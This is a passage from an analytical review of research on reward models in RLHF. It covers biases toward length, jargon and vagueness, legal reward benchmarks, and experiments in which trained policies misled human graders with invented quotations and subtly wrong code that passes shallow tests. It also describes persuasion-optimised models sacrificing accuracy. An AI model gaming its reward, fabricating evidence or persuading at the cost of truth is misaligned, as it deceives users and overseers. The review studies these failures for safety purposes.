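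This is good evidence that training on easy material can draw out knowledge a model already has. But the training labels were correct answers, and the models answered questions rather than judging between two pieces of prose. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) came closer to RLHF by training an evaluator on easier problems and using it to select or reward answers to harder ones. The problems involved reasoning, so an evaluator could mark individual steps as right or wrong.

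Burns and colleagues found that models trained on easy chess puzzles improved on puzzles overall, but on the hardest ones they did no better than without the training, and sometimes slightly worse.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

The main experiments by Burns and colleagues kept the hard examples and used imperfect labels. A small language model labelled the examples in place of a fallible rater, and the researchers trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained the larger model separately on the correct labels to see how well it could do. They then reported how much of the performance gap between the small model and the correctly trained larger model the student closed. A student scores 0% if it does no better than the small model and 100% if it matches the larger model trained on correct labels.

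Across 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. When predicting preferences in the data OpenAI used for ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered only about 10%, and almost never more than 20%. The correct labels in that task were human preferences, so even a student that recovered the whole gap would have learned to predict what raters preferred, including any mistakes they shared. The experiment therefore does not show whether a reward model can be more accurate than its raters.

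Students also copied their supervisors' errors. On the preference data, the accuracy of students much larger than their supervisors often rose and then fell before the first pass through the data ended. An extra training term that reinforced students' confident predictions raised recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student, but it did not solve the problem for preferences.

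Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, which is encouraging, but this may be because the errors were hard to predict. Adding the supervisor's verdict to each question made copying trivial, and recovery fell to almost nothing. Even with the extra training term, it averaged about 5%. Human approval may be easier for a language model to predict than a smaller model's mistakes, because language models learn from text that people wrote. Newer models may know more tax law than those of 2023, but they may also be better at predicting what a lay rater will like.

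*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves that, in regression, a student's error is smaller than its supervisor's by at least the student's misfit to the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. A student that copies the labels perfectly also copies the supervisor's errors, so the guaranteed improvement is zero.

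### Later tests

Experiments in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) give more reason for caution. The team trained reward models (students) on labels from smaller models (supervisors), then tested them on preference data from other sources, using three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets. A student trained on one harmlessness dataset beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on new examples from the same dataset, but by only 0.52 points on another. The team's own method, which keeps the student's internal representations close to their original state, generally transferred better, but it did not always work. One student trained with it slightly beat its supervisor on the original helpfulness dataset but fell 2.61 points below it on a different one.

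Le and colleagues measured agreement with preferences, not accuracy, as was also the case with the ChatGPT data. But if a reward model trained on one set of helpfulness ratings predicts another set poorly, a developer cannot assume that one that scores arithmetic answers accurately will do the same for tax answers.

Success in training may also be weak evidence that a model has learned the right thing. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studied models trained directly on imperfect rewards for reasoning. The models that generalised had improved steadily over a long period, while those that quickly reached the maximum reward generalised poorly.

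*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when another feature stands out more than the truth does. Each method had to identify which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct. When the researchers added a remark that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation instead usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the verb tense by less than 2. The researchers suspect that the character's agreement lowered accuracy the most because it stood out most to the model.

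One method learned from easy true-or-false statements, in the hope that it would carry over to harder ones, but it was no more reliable than the others. The study used prompts and simple classifiers that read a model's internal state and did not train reward models, so it is indirect evidence about RLHF. But persuasiveness may well stand out in the same way, and in real preference data it also predicts what raters choose.

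Removing the pairs that raters cannot check is therefore not enough. If the remaining pairs are nearly all agreement pairs, a reward model can fit them by learning either accuracy or persuasiveness, and the data do not determine which. The reward model also needs conflict pairs that raters can check. For example, a confident answer to whether 2100 will be a leap year might be yes, because 2100 is divisible by four. The right answer is no, because a year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. As in the home sale, the confident answer applies a real rule and misses an exception, but here any rater can look up the exception in a minute. None of these experiments tested whether a reward model trained on such pairs would prefer the right answer about the home sale.

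## What reward models are measured to prefer

Researchers can test what a trained reward model has learned from its rankings by giving it pairs of answers and recording which one it scores higher. The results depend on how the two answers differ and on who decided which was better. Some studies change only how an answer reads, while others compare better and worse answers to legal questions, or sound advice with harmful advice.

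### Length, lists, jargon, agreement and vagueness

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features that are common in text written by language models: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness (making many general claims instead of a few specific ones). The researchers built their own pairs of answers because long answers in an ordinary dataset tend to differ from short ones in other ways too, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of length.

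For each question, GPT-4o wrote an answer and then rewrote it to add one feature, for example by making it longer without changing anything else. It then rewrote that version to remove the feature. Rewriting leaves its own traces, so the test compared the two rewritten versions, which both had them, and left out the original. There were 100 pairs for each feature. The questions about length, lists and jargon came from real chatbot users. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy. For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing.

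Four open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, scored the pairs. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority choice counted as the human preference. The reward models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, and people chose it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Averaged over all five features, the reward models' choice differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations.

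The conflict was smallest for lists, at about 13%, but that is weak evidence of shared judgement. The reward models preferred the structured answer 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often. Two graders who each picked the list at random at that rate would conflict on only 19% of pairs:

2 × 0.895 × 0.105 ≈ 0.19

For jargon, conflict exceeded 50%, slightly more than the 48.5% expected if the reward models' choices had nothing to do with people's.

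Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how strongly each feature predicted the choice. The average correlation was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. The two figures should have been similar if the reward models had simply reproduced their raters' preferences, so part of the problem seems to come from how the models learn rather than from the raters.

How large a part is harder to say, because the people in the test were not the people behind the training labels. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one of the two answers was a list, the labels favoured it 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, they favoured it 54.4% of the time. By the log-odds formula, a reward model that learned the second tendency exactly would give jargon a bonus of

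ln(0.544 ÷ 0.456) ≈ 0.18 points

This tiny bonus could decide nearly every controlled pair, because the two answers differ in little else. Counting wins and ignoring their margins therefore makes a weak preference in the labels look like a strong one in the reward model.

That explanation doesn't account for the reward models' preference for longer answers. People usually rejected the longer answer in the test, and length correlated with the labels in the training sample in about the same way. The preference may come from how the reward models learned, or from the language models they started from.

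The human verdicts were noisy. The paper's agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. The score for length was 71.9%, so only about 16% of the votes were unanimous. Three people flipping coins would be unanimous 25% of the time, although these judges could also call a tie, which makes unanimity rarer. Even a reward model that perfectly predicted people's average preference would often differ from the majority vote of three judges. But noise tends to pull percentages towards 50%, so it cannot explain why people chose the longer answer so much less often than the reward models did.

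Wu and Aji's crowd workers favoured longer answers, but in this experiment GPT-4o was instructed only to add length. People may dislike padding even if they like fuller answers, and a reward model that has learned to score longer answers higher may not distinguish the two.

Vagueness is the only one of the five features that experts judged. The questions required specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers compared the answers. They agreed with one another more than the lay judges did on any other feature, though they knew what the experiment was testing. The reward models chose the vague answer about 61% of the time, and their choices differed from the experts' on more than half the pairs. In one published example, the experts preferred an answer that described particular methods, and the reward models preferred a list of broad headings. A reply to the home-sale question could likewise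 say, truthfully, that the tax depends on ownership, use and personal circumstances without telling the owner whether any was due.

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced these preferences by training the reward models further on just 500 to 1,000 new pairs of answers per feature, in which GPT-4o had added the unwanted feature to the rejected answer. The preference for vague answers fell by about 30 percentage points and the preference for jargon by 26, with almost no change on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. The reward models' disagreement with people fell clearly only for those two features. It rose slightly for lists and sycophancy, which the reward models had not favoured more than people did before this training.

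### Agreement and stated confidence

People chose the more sycophantic answer about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. Three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time, so replacing lay raters with one of these judges would have made this bias worse.

In that experiment, GPT-4o only made the agreeable answers validate the user's view more warmly, so they were not necessarily wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) studied the more serious case, where agreeing with the user meant giving a wrong answer. It found that people and preference models (another name for reward models) sometimes preferred a convincingly written answer of this kind to a correct one. Both made this mistake on such pairs, called conflict pairs, which fits the idea that a reward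 model inherits its raters' errors.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) found that reward models tended to favour answers that came with a high confidence score, regardless of how good the answers were. A numerical score is easier to isolate than a confident tone, so this is fairly direct evidence that reward models respond to the same sort of cue that misled crowd workers.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' results show where reward models depart from human preferences. They did not check whether the answers were right, and none of the five features in the rewriting experiment is the same as inaccuracy. Testing whether a reward model picks the right answer in a difficult field requires someone to establish which answer is right.

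### Two legal benchmarks with one name

Two groups have published legal tests of reward models. Both tests are called LegalRewardBench, but they measure different things. One is by Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, and the other is by Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*.

| | Huang and colleagues | Franzone and colleagues |
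|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,331 | 1,220 |
| Law | Mainly Chinese | Criminal law of Victoria, Australia |
| Source of the labels | Rules or a model, then law students | A model |
| What decides most pairs | Quality against a rubric | Whether to answer or abstain |

The first benchmark covers 41 kinds of task, from reciting a statute to drafting an indictment. About 30 language models wrote the answers, and annotators with legal knowledge wrote rubrics (lists of criteria) based on reference answers. Fixed rules scored three kinds of task, which make up 182 of the answer pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the rest against the rubrics. Five master's students in law then checked the pairs, and Huang and colleagues kept only those where the student agreed with the automatic score. The checking took 560 hours, or about 25 minutes for each pair they kept, far longer than Hosking and colleagues' crowd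 workers had.

The benchmark compares scalar reward models, which return a single number as InstructGPT's did, with ordinary language models prompted to act as judges. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Prompted judge | 86.85% |
| GPT-5.5 | Prompted judge | 83.66% |
| Skywork V2, built on Qwen3-8B | Scalar reward model | 78.14% |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted judge | 75.69% |
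| Skywork V2, built on Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar reward model | 70.85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompted judge | 67.36% |

The best scalar model scored almost nine points below the leader, and the other five scored between 62.58% and 71.37%. Huang and colleagues conclude that strong general models are currently the most reliable choice for judging legal answers. That is good advice for developers choosing a tool, but the results don't show that preference training makes a model worse at law, because the scalar models have at most 8 billion parameters and the leading judges are presumably far larger. Each of the two Skywork reward models scored two to four points higher than the language model it came from, which is a fairer comparison. Preference training seems to have helped a little, although the two kinds of model also gave their verdicts in different ways.

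When two people independently checked a 5% sample of the pairs, they agreed on the labels 79% of the time, or 84% excluding ties. Some of the leader's remaining errors may therefore be on pairs that law students would also disagree about.

Length may have helped the weaker models. The better answers in this benchmark are on average a third longer than the worse ones, so a reward model that favors length would often pick the better answer just by choosing the longer one. The difference in length is largest for tasks about decisions, such as predicting a court's sentence, where the better answers are almost twice as long. It nearly disappears for tasks about legal knowledge. All six scalar models scored higher on decisions than on knowledge, while the top three prompted judges scored higher on knowledge. This is the pattern to expect if the scalar models favored length, but it doesn't prove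 that they did, because the tasks differ in other ways.

A score well above 50% also doesn't guarantee that a reward model is useful. Huang and colleagues had a small language model write four answers to each question from two other legal benchmarks, then had various reward models pick the best. The small model averaged 51.02 points without selection and 54.29 when Claude Opus 4.5 picked. It averaged only 50.94 when an older Skywork reward model picked, although that reward model had scored 67.02% on the pairs. The samples were small, but a plausible explanation is that the benchmark of pairs includes only those with a clear difference in quality, while four answers from the same model may be much closer to one another.

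### Reference answers

Judges did much better when given the reference answer. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 86.85% to 91.81%, which removed more than a third of its errors, and GPT-5.2 rose from 80.54% to 88.73%. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, rose from 77.84% to 86.14%, nearly matching the score of the leader, Claude Opus 4.7, without the reference answer.

Part of this gain follows from how Huang and colleagues made the labels. In the two sentence-prediction tasks, an answer starts with 100 points and loses one for every month by which it misses the reference sentence. A judge that knows the reference can find the better answer by subtraction, without understanding criminal law. These tasks account for 137 of the 296 pairs about decisions, and Claude's accuracy across all 296 rose from 87.50% to 96.11%. In the other tasks, annotators had based the rubrics on the reference answers, so the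 reference again gave the judge information used to make the labels.

The help was less reliable for drafting legal documents, where many different texts can be good. Claude gained three points, but GPT-4o lost three and Kimi K2.5 lost five. Asking a judge to write its own rubric before comparing the answers did not reliably help on any kind of task and lowered Kimi's overall score by almost nine points. Huang and colleagues suspect that such rubrics are too generic, with criteria such as clarity and completeness instead of the legal point at issue. A judge without information about the partial exclusion for home sales would be unlikely to list it as a criterion.

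### Answering or abstaining

The Australian benchmark tests whether a reward model favours answers that stay within the evidence. Franzone and colleagues started with 100 expert-written questions about a guide to criminal charges in Victoria. For each question, they assembled sets of ten passages. Half of the sets included the passage that supports the answer, and the other half left out both that passage and related ones. Four language models answered from the passages alone, and another model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled the answers.

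If the supporting passage was present, an attempt to answer ranked above a refusal, and attempts ranked by faithfulness to the passages, then correctness, then completeness. If the passage was absent, a refusal ranked above any attempt. This rule may suit a legal research tool, but it isn't the same as ranking by accuracy, because a model that stated the law of Victoria correctly from memory would rank below one that said the passages were insufficient.

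In 957 of the 1,220 pairs, the winner depends on whether to answer or abstain, and in only 56 on whether the answer states the law correctly. Franzone and colleagues had three other models repeat the labelling, and 91.7% of the pairs kept the same winner. Experts wrote the questions and the reference answers, but no legal expert checked the generated answers.

Length is again correlated with the labels. Refusals averaged about 11 tokens (words or pieces of words) and attempts roughly 100. If every attempt is longer than every refusal, a reward model that ignored the passages and always picked the longer answer would be right on the 610 pairs where answering was correct and wrong on the 347 where abstaining was, an accuracy of 64%.

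The way a model turns answers into scores can have the opposite bias. Most of the models that Franzone and colleagues tested are ordinary language models with no reward score of their own. For one general benchmark, the researchers scored an answer by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token. Every extra token lowers the total. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each score

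10 × ln 0.5 ≈ −6.9

and 100 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each score

100 × ln 0.8 ≈ −22.3

The short answer scores higher, although the model assigned each of its tokens a lower probability. On that benchmark, most of the untrained models did well when the better answer was more concise and badly when it was more complete. For the legal benchmark, the researchers divided the total score by the number of tokens, which removes the penalty for length.

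They then trained some of the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the chosen answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. Training on the original legal pairs raised Ministral-8B's accuracy only from 59.3% to 61.9%. The researchers then had the refusals and the worse answers rewritten to match the better ones in length while keeping their faults. Training on these pairs raised accuracy to 81.8%, and adding general pairs raised it to 84.9%. The test pairs seem to have been rewritten in a similar way, so the model may have learned to recognise some of the style of the rewriting. Still, both versions of the legal data had the same number of questions, and only the length-matched version improved accuracy much.

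Two American tests show more clearly what the model had learned. Before training, Ministral-8B almost always answered "yes" to yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, so it got every "yes" question right but only 0.3% of the "no" questions. After training, it got 60.7% of the "yes" questions and 74.2% of the "no" questions right. On 117 bar exam questions, which require choosing between competing legal conclusions, it improved only from 56.4% to 60.7%, a difference that chance could explain. Learning to follow the evidence it was given apparently did little to improve its knowledge of the law.

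The most telling result for RLHF comes from a scalar reward model in the Skywork family, which Franzone and colleagues also tested on the general benchmark. When the passages did not contain the answer, the model scored the refusal higher in only 2% of cases. When they did contain it, the model scored the answer above an unnecessary refusal in only 70% of cases, so it did not reward every attempt to answer. But training a policy on such a reward would do little to encourage it to say that it lacked information. In the home sale, the question leaves out the distance to the new workplace, and a good answer has to say so.

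### Medical and financial advice with reversed labels

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, trained reward models to favour bad medical or financial advice and found that the models came to favour bad advice in nearly every field tested. The study's design limits what this result shows about unreliable raters.

The researchers used the same two Skywork V2 models that appear in the table of legal scores. A language model wrote questions and, in separate passes, a harmful and a sound answer to each. In one example, a 27-year-old has 11,000 dollars of credit card debt at 22% interest and an employer who matches pension contributions, and asks what to do first. The harmful answer recommends giving up the match to pay off the card, on the false grounds that a month's interest is more than a year's match. The interest is about 200 dollars a month, while the match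 is worth several thousand a year. The researchers deliberately labelled the harmful answer as the better one in all 1,000 training pairs.

The test used 799 new pairs of sound and harmful answers, written by a different language model and covering eight fields of advice. Before the extra training, both reward models scored the sound answer higher in every pair. Afterwards, the Llama-based model usually preferred the harmful one. In the seven fields it had not trained on, it did so in an average of 86% of pairs after medical training and 97% after financial training. For legal advice, the figures were 97% and 100%, respectively. (The paper gives two totals for the financial version across all eight fields, 97.6% and 95.5%.) The Qwen-based model behaved similarly.

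The effect was weaker on open-ended questions, such as what someone would do as ruler of the world. There the reward models preferred the harmful answer in 17% to 51% of pairs. Their overall scores on RewardBench 2, a standard test, fell by only three to five points, so a developer who looked just at the overall score could have missed the change.

The experiment shows that what a reward model learns from labels in one field can carry over to others. People who hope a reward model will learn accuracy from questions raters can check are relying on the same kind of carry-over, but here the model carried over a preference for worse answers. The experiment doesn't show what happens when lay raters make subtle mistakes on some pairs. Its labels marked the worse answer as better every time, which real raters don't do. Real raters would probably also reject much of the advice in the experiment,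 because the researchers had asked for errors obvious to anyone who knows the topic.

The same two reward models had perfect scores before training, so they could evidently tell sound advice from plainly dangerous advice, in law as elsewhere. They were much less reliable when the difference was finer, picking the better answer in 71% and 78% of the Chinese legal pairs. Differences in language and legal system may explain some of the gap.

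The control group may be more relevant to lay raters than the main experiment. Puri and Prakash trained other copies of the reward models on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the politer one. The Llama-based model then preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of the test pairs, up from none, and in 22% of the medical test pairs. The medical figure reached 40% when the researchers retrained all of the model's parameters instead of only a small added set.

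The politer answers were also longer, more hedged and less specific than the answers they were compared with, and the harmful answers in the test contained more hedges than the sound ones. The control models may therefore have picked some harmful answers because of their hedges. Even then, labels about style would still have made a reward model worse at judging substance, but this result comes from a few training runs and needs repeating.

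Puri and Prakash also looked inside the models. A scalar reward model represents the end of an answer as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow, and compares it with a fixed arrow of length about 1. The reward is the length of the first arrow times the cosine of the angle between them. In the original Llama-based model, sound answers lay on average at 77.9 degrees and harmful ones at 92.8 degrees, so their rewards were roughly

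145 × cos 77.9° ≈ 30

144 × cos 92.8° ≈ −7

Politeness training shrank the gap from 14.9 degrees to 1.2 and reduced the sound answer's average lead from 37 points to 3. Training on harmful labels similarly shrank the gap, then pushed the harmful answers about one degree past the sound ones. Any narrow training may therefore leave sound and harmful answers so close together that a small further shift can reverse their order. The researchers have not shown that the reversal requires this narrowing, and they did not train a policy on the altered rewards.

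### Whose preferences the reward models learned

All four recent studies tested Skywork reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four models trained on version 0.2 of the Skywork data, Huang and colleagues tested several Skywork models, Franzone and colleagues tested one, and Puri and Prakash tested two. The studies are therefore less independent than they look, and other developers' reward models may have different faults.

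These models also learned from sources other than lay people. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the labels in version 0.2 as human preferences, but that version pools several datasets, including one designed to correct biases in automatic evaluators. The V2 models trained on 26 million pairs that people and AI systems had curated together. If such a model gives higher scores to long or vague answers, the cause could be the raters, a model that helped with the labelling, the language model it was built on, or the training itself.

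Separating these causes would require training the same language model twice on the same answers, once with lay rankings and once with expert rankings, and testing both versions on pairs checked for accuracy. None of these studies did that, and none tested tax answers. The closest substitute is the financial pairs, which contain plainly bad advice.

Another experiment by Huang and colleagues comes closest to testing better labels. They built about 39,000 legal training pairs, mostly from exam questions, and had GPT-5.2 score the answers with the reference answer in view, so the labels should have been more accurate than a lay rater's. A scalar reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B and trained on these pairs scored 72.58% on the benchmark, compared with 65.78% for the same language model used as a prompted judge. But one built on the stronger Qwen3-8B scored only 72.95%, compared with 75.69% for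 the prompted judge. For the stronger model, labels based on the right answer did not make up for the accuracy lost in turning it into a scalar reward model.

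## What a model learns when trained on such a reward

Errors in a reward model reach users when a policy trains on that model's scores. The policy can gain reward by being right more often or by sounding more convincing, and experiments have produced both results.

### How training magnifies a small difference

In the version of RLHF behind InstructGPT, the policy gains from a high score and loses from drifting away from its starting point. If training strikes the best possible balance between the two, the final probability of each answer is proportional to

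starting probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

where β is the strength of the penalty on drift.

In the home-sale example, the reward model scored the right answer 0.24 points below the confident one. Suppose the policy at first gives the right answer 60% of the time and the confident one 40%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If β is 0.5, training multiplies those odds by e^(−0.48), or about 0.62, and the right answer's share falls to 48%. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds by e^(−2.4), or about 0.09, and the share falls to 12%.

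The raters in that example chose the right answer 44% of the time, and with a weak penalty the policy is wrong far more often than they were. A weak penalty also magnifies the reward model's preference when that preference is correct. If the reward model had scored the right answer 0.24 points higher than the wrong one, the weak penalty would have raised the right answer's share to 94%.

Real training doesn't reach this ideal balance, and it changes general habits, such as tone, rather than one answer at a time. The formula shows that a small error in the reward can have a large effect, but not how often this happens.

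### More approval without more right answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured whether people accept more wrong answers from a policy after RLHF than before. They used two tasks with known right answers. The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. Each question had two options, the right answer and the most popular wrong one, and the policy had to pick one and argue for it. The programming task came from APPS, a set of algorithm problems. A program counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

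The policies were small 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. The researchers first trained them to imitate existing arguments and programs, then applied reinforcement learning with one of three rewards.

For reading, the researchers trained one reward model on people's verdicts on arguments about this kind of question, and another on about 38,700 general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a prompt to two models and pick the better answer. For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so the researchers instead rewarded the policy if its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. They chose this substitute because graders in a pilot had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. Its correlation with graders' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between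 different graders' verdicts (0.63).

People then graded the policy's answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after training, without knowing which version had written them. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each reading answer, with the passage on the screen. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Graders earned more money for correct verdicts. The researchers had also dismissed applicants who made too many mistakes in a trial round, especially those who simply agreed with the model.

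| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Graders approved more answers after training in all three cases, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The researchers calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so its rise doesn't come from a change in which questions the policy got wrong.

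With the task-specific reward, graders were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. They also probably accepted fewer of the right answers than before. If about half of the answers were wrong, a 24-point rise in the acceptance of wrong answers should by itself have raised overall approval by about 12 points, but approval rose by only 6.

The error rate rose for most individual graders (71% and 76% in the two reading experiments and 90% in programming), so a few gullible graders did not cause these results. Graders also tried at least as hard on the trained policy's answers as on the earlier ones. In the reading task they used the full three minutes for both versions, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The programming result is the least certain because it depends on ten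 graders and only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.049).

The graders had three minutes, but a 5,000-token passage has roughly 3,700 words and takes about a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary pace. Although they were able readers with the source in front of them, they lacked the time to read it all and had to rely on the policy's argument to decide where to look.

### How the wrong answers convinced graders

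Before training, the reading policy often argued badly for wrong answers. In one case it began by defending one option and finished by defending the other, which graders noticed. After training, it argued consistently for one conclusion, and the logical faults in its arguments were harder to see.

Both the untrained and the trained policy invented evidence, but the trained policy's inventions were more plausible. One question concerned the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. The untrained policy defended the wrong option with general remarks about publishers' costs, while the trained policy defended it with fabricated quotations, including a claim that open access would add 1.7 billion dollars a year to the British economy. A grader agreed with the trained policy, citing the statistics. Even if the figure were real, a gain to the national economy would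 not show that publishers would have more money, which was the point at issue. In other cases the trained policy selectively quoted real fragments of the passage, so a grader who checked the quotations would have found them there.

The programming policy had trained on two easy tests, and its wrong programs also passed easy tests that the policy had never seen. In published examples, they passed all three to five tests that a grader wrote. Wrong programs from the untrained policy typically failed the first one. In one pair, the trained policy's program passed only 26.8% of the full test set and the untrained policy's passed 58.3%, but the grader caught the error in the better program because its structure was clear.

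The trained policy's wrong programs were generally harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so graders relied more on their own tests. The programs also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that graders looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained the policies with rewards for correctness. The reading policy earned a reward only for choosing the correct option, and the programming policy only for passing every test. Correctness rose in both tasks. On 160 of the questions, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the original rewards, so reinforcement learning itself does not explain the larger increase.

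The false positive rate in the reading half of this control is hard to interpret. The reward did not depend on the arguments, so they stayed unconvincing, and graders often said they were unsure. The researchers counted "unsure" as a rejection, which keeps the false positive rate low whether or not graders could tell that an answer was wrong. The programming half had no such arguments, and graders became both more confident and better calibrated.

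### The missing passages

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code behind the experiments and concluded that bugs may explain much of the result. Their most serious findings concern the reading task.

The reward models received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The critics object that the paper doesn't mention this. Its appendix does list the training inputs, and the passage is not among them, but the main text doesn't point out the omission or discuss its consequences.

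The policy received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether these shortened passages contained enough information to answer the questions. It classified 88.6% of the training passages and 86.4% of the validation passages as insufficient. GPT-4o can make mistakes, but it picked the correct option more than 90% of the time when it had the full passage, so these estimates are probably roughly right.

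When the critics reran the original code, the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. Such a policy is right about half the time regardless of the questions. Training could then improve its arguments but not its choices, which fits the original paper's finding that approval rose but the number of right answers did not.

The critics then repeated the experiment with the general reward model and several changes. Both the policy and the reward model received the whole passage. The policy was the newer Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which can process much longer texts. It generated its reasoning before choosing an option, whereas the original policy chose first and generated its argument afterwards. The new prompts also described a system that marks each quotation as verified or unverified, depending on whether it matches the passage. In this version,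 accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose.

To separate the causes, Chandna and colleagues ran the new model and prompts with the passages cut short for the policy and withheld from the reward model, as in the original run. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the improvement required the full text. But unlike in the original run, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so that difference must come from the new model or the new prompts.

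The critics take this as a sign that the original finding is fragile, and it may be. But the original paper's main finding was that people approved of more answers while correctness barely changed, not that accuracy fell. A policy whose accuracy stays near chance while its reward rises could still be learning to argue more convincingly for wrong answers. Only human graders could have shown whether it was, and the critics did not repeat the human study, reasoning that a policy has to exploit the reward model before it can mislead people. They also tested only one of the three settings, and long passages made each run expensive.

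In a reply that the critics published, the original team said it had limited the information deliberately. It argued that a reward model without the passage represents people who don't have time to check a long article. The team also said that it had not rewarded deception or given the policy examples of it, and that cutting long texts short is common in widely used training software. The critics answer that the earlier studies cited as precedent gave their judges other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

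### How much of the result stands

Withholding the passage from the reward model is an extreme version of a real problem. A rater who compares the two home-sale answers without opening Publication 523 also lacks the text needed to check them. The reply is convincing on this point, although the paper should have disclosed this design.

Withholding the passage from the policy is much harder to defend. A language model that answers tax questions has usually been trained on a good deal of tax guidance and can often search for more, so it has some chance of earning its reward by being right. In the reading experiment, the policy mostly had no such chance, so all it could learn was to persuade. The 24-point rise in the false positive rate therefore comes from an extreme case and shouldn't be used as an estimate for ordinary RLHF.

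Nobody has disputed that motivated readers with the source at hand accepted many more wrong answers after a policy had trained on a reward model that could not check them. This remains direct evidence that persuasiveness learned from a reward model also works on people.

The programming result depends less on the disputed choices. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The result's weakness is that the reward came from two fixed tests rather than rankings. It shows the effect of training a policy against a shallow check, and the graders' own checks were similarly shallow.

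The corrected run is good evidence that RLHF can improve accuracy when the policy can find the answer and the reward model can see the source. It doesn't show that the remaining wrong answers became easier to spot. The rise in accuracy would matter even if they did not. If graders had accepted 70.2% of the wrong answers in both cases, accepted errors would make up

0.50 × 0.702 ≈ 35%

of all answers at an accuracy of 50%, and

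0.28 × 0.702 ≈ 20%

at an accuracy of 72%.

Advice on law, medicine or tax falls between the two experiments. The policy can often find the relevant rule, but the reward comes from people who did not look it up. Neither team tested that combination. To do so, they would have had to give the full passage to the policy but not to the reward model, then ask people to grade the results.

### A reward for changing minds

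*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which persuasion was the explicit goal. Nearly 77,000 adults in the UK talked with language models that argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

One method for making the models more persuasive used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 56,283 earlier conversations. It learned to predict how far a reply would shift the participant's opinion, unlike an ordinary preference reward model, which learns which of two replies people prefer or think more accurate. At each turn the chat model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies, depending on the experiment, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. The reward model was not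 used to train a policy.

With two Llama 3.1 models, this selection raised persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the models imitated about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points and made no significant difference to persuasion. Training on persuasive material therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy. The imitated conversations may have been more accurate than what the models would have written themselves.

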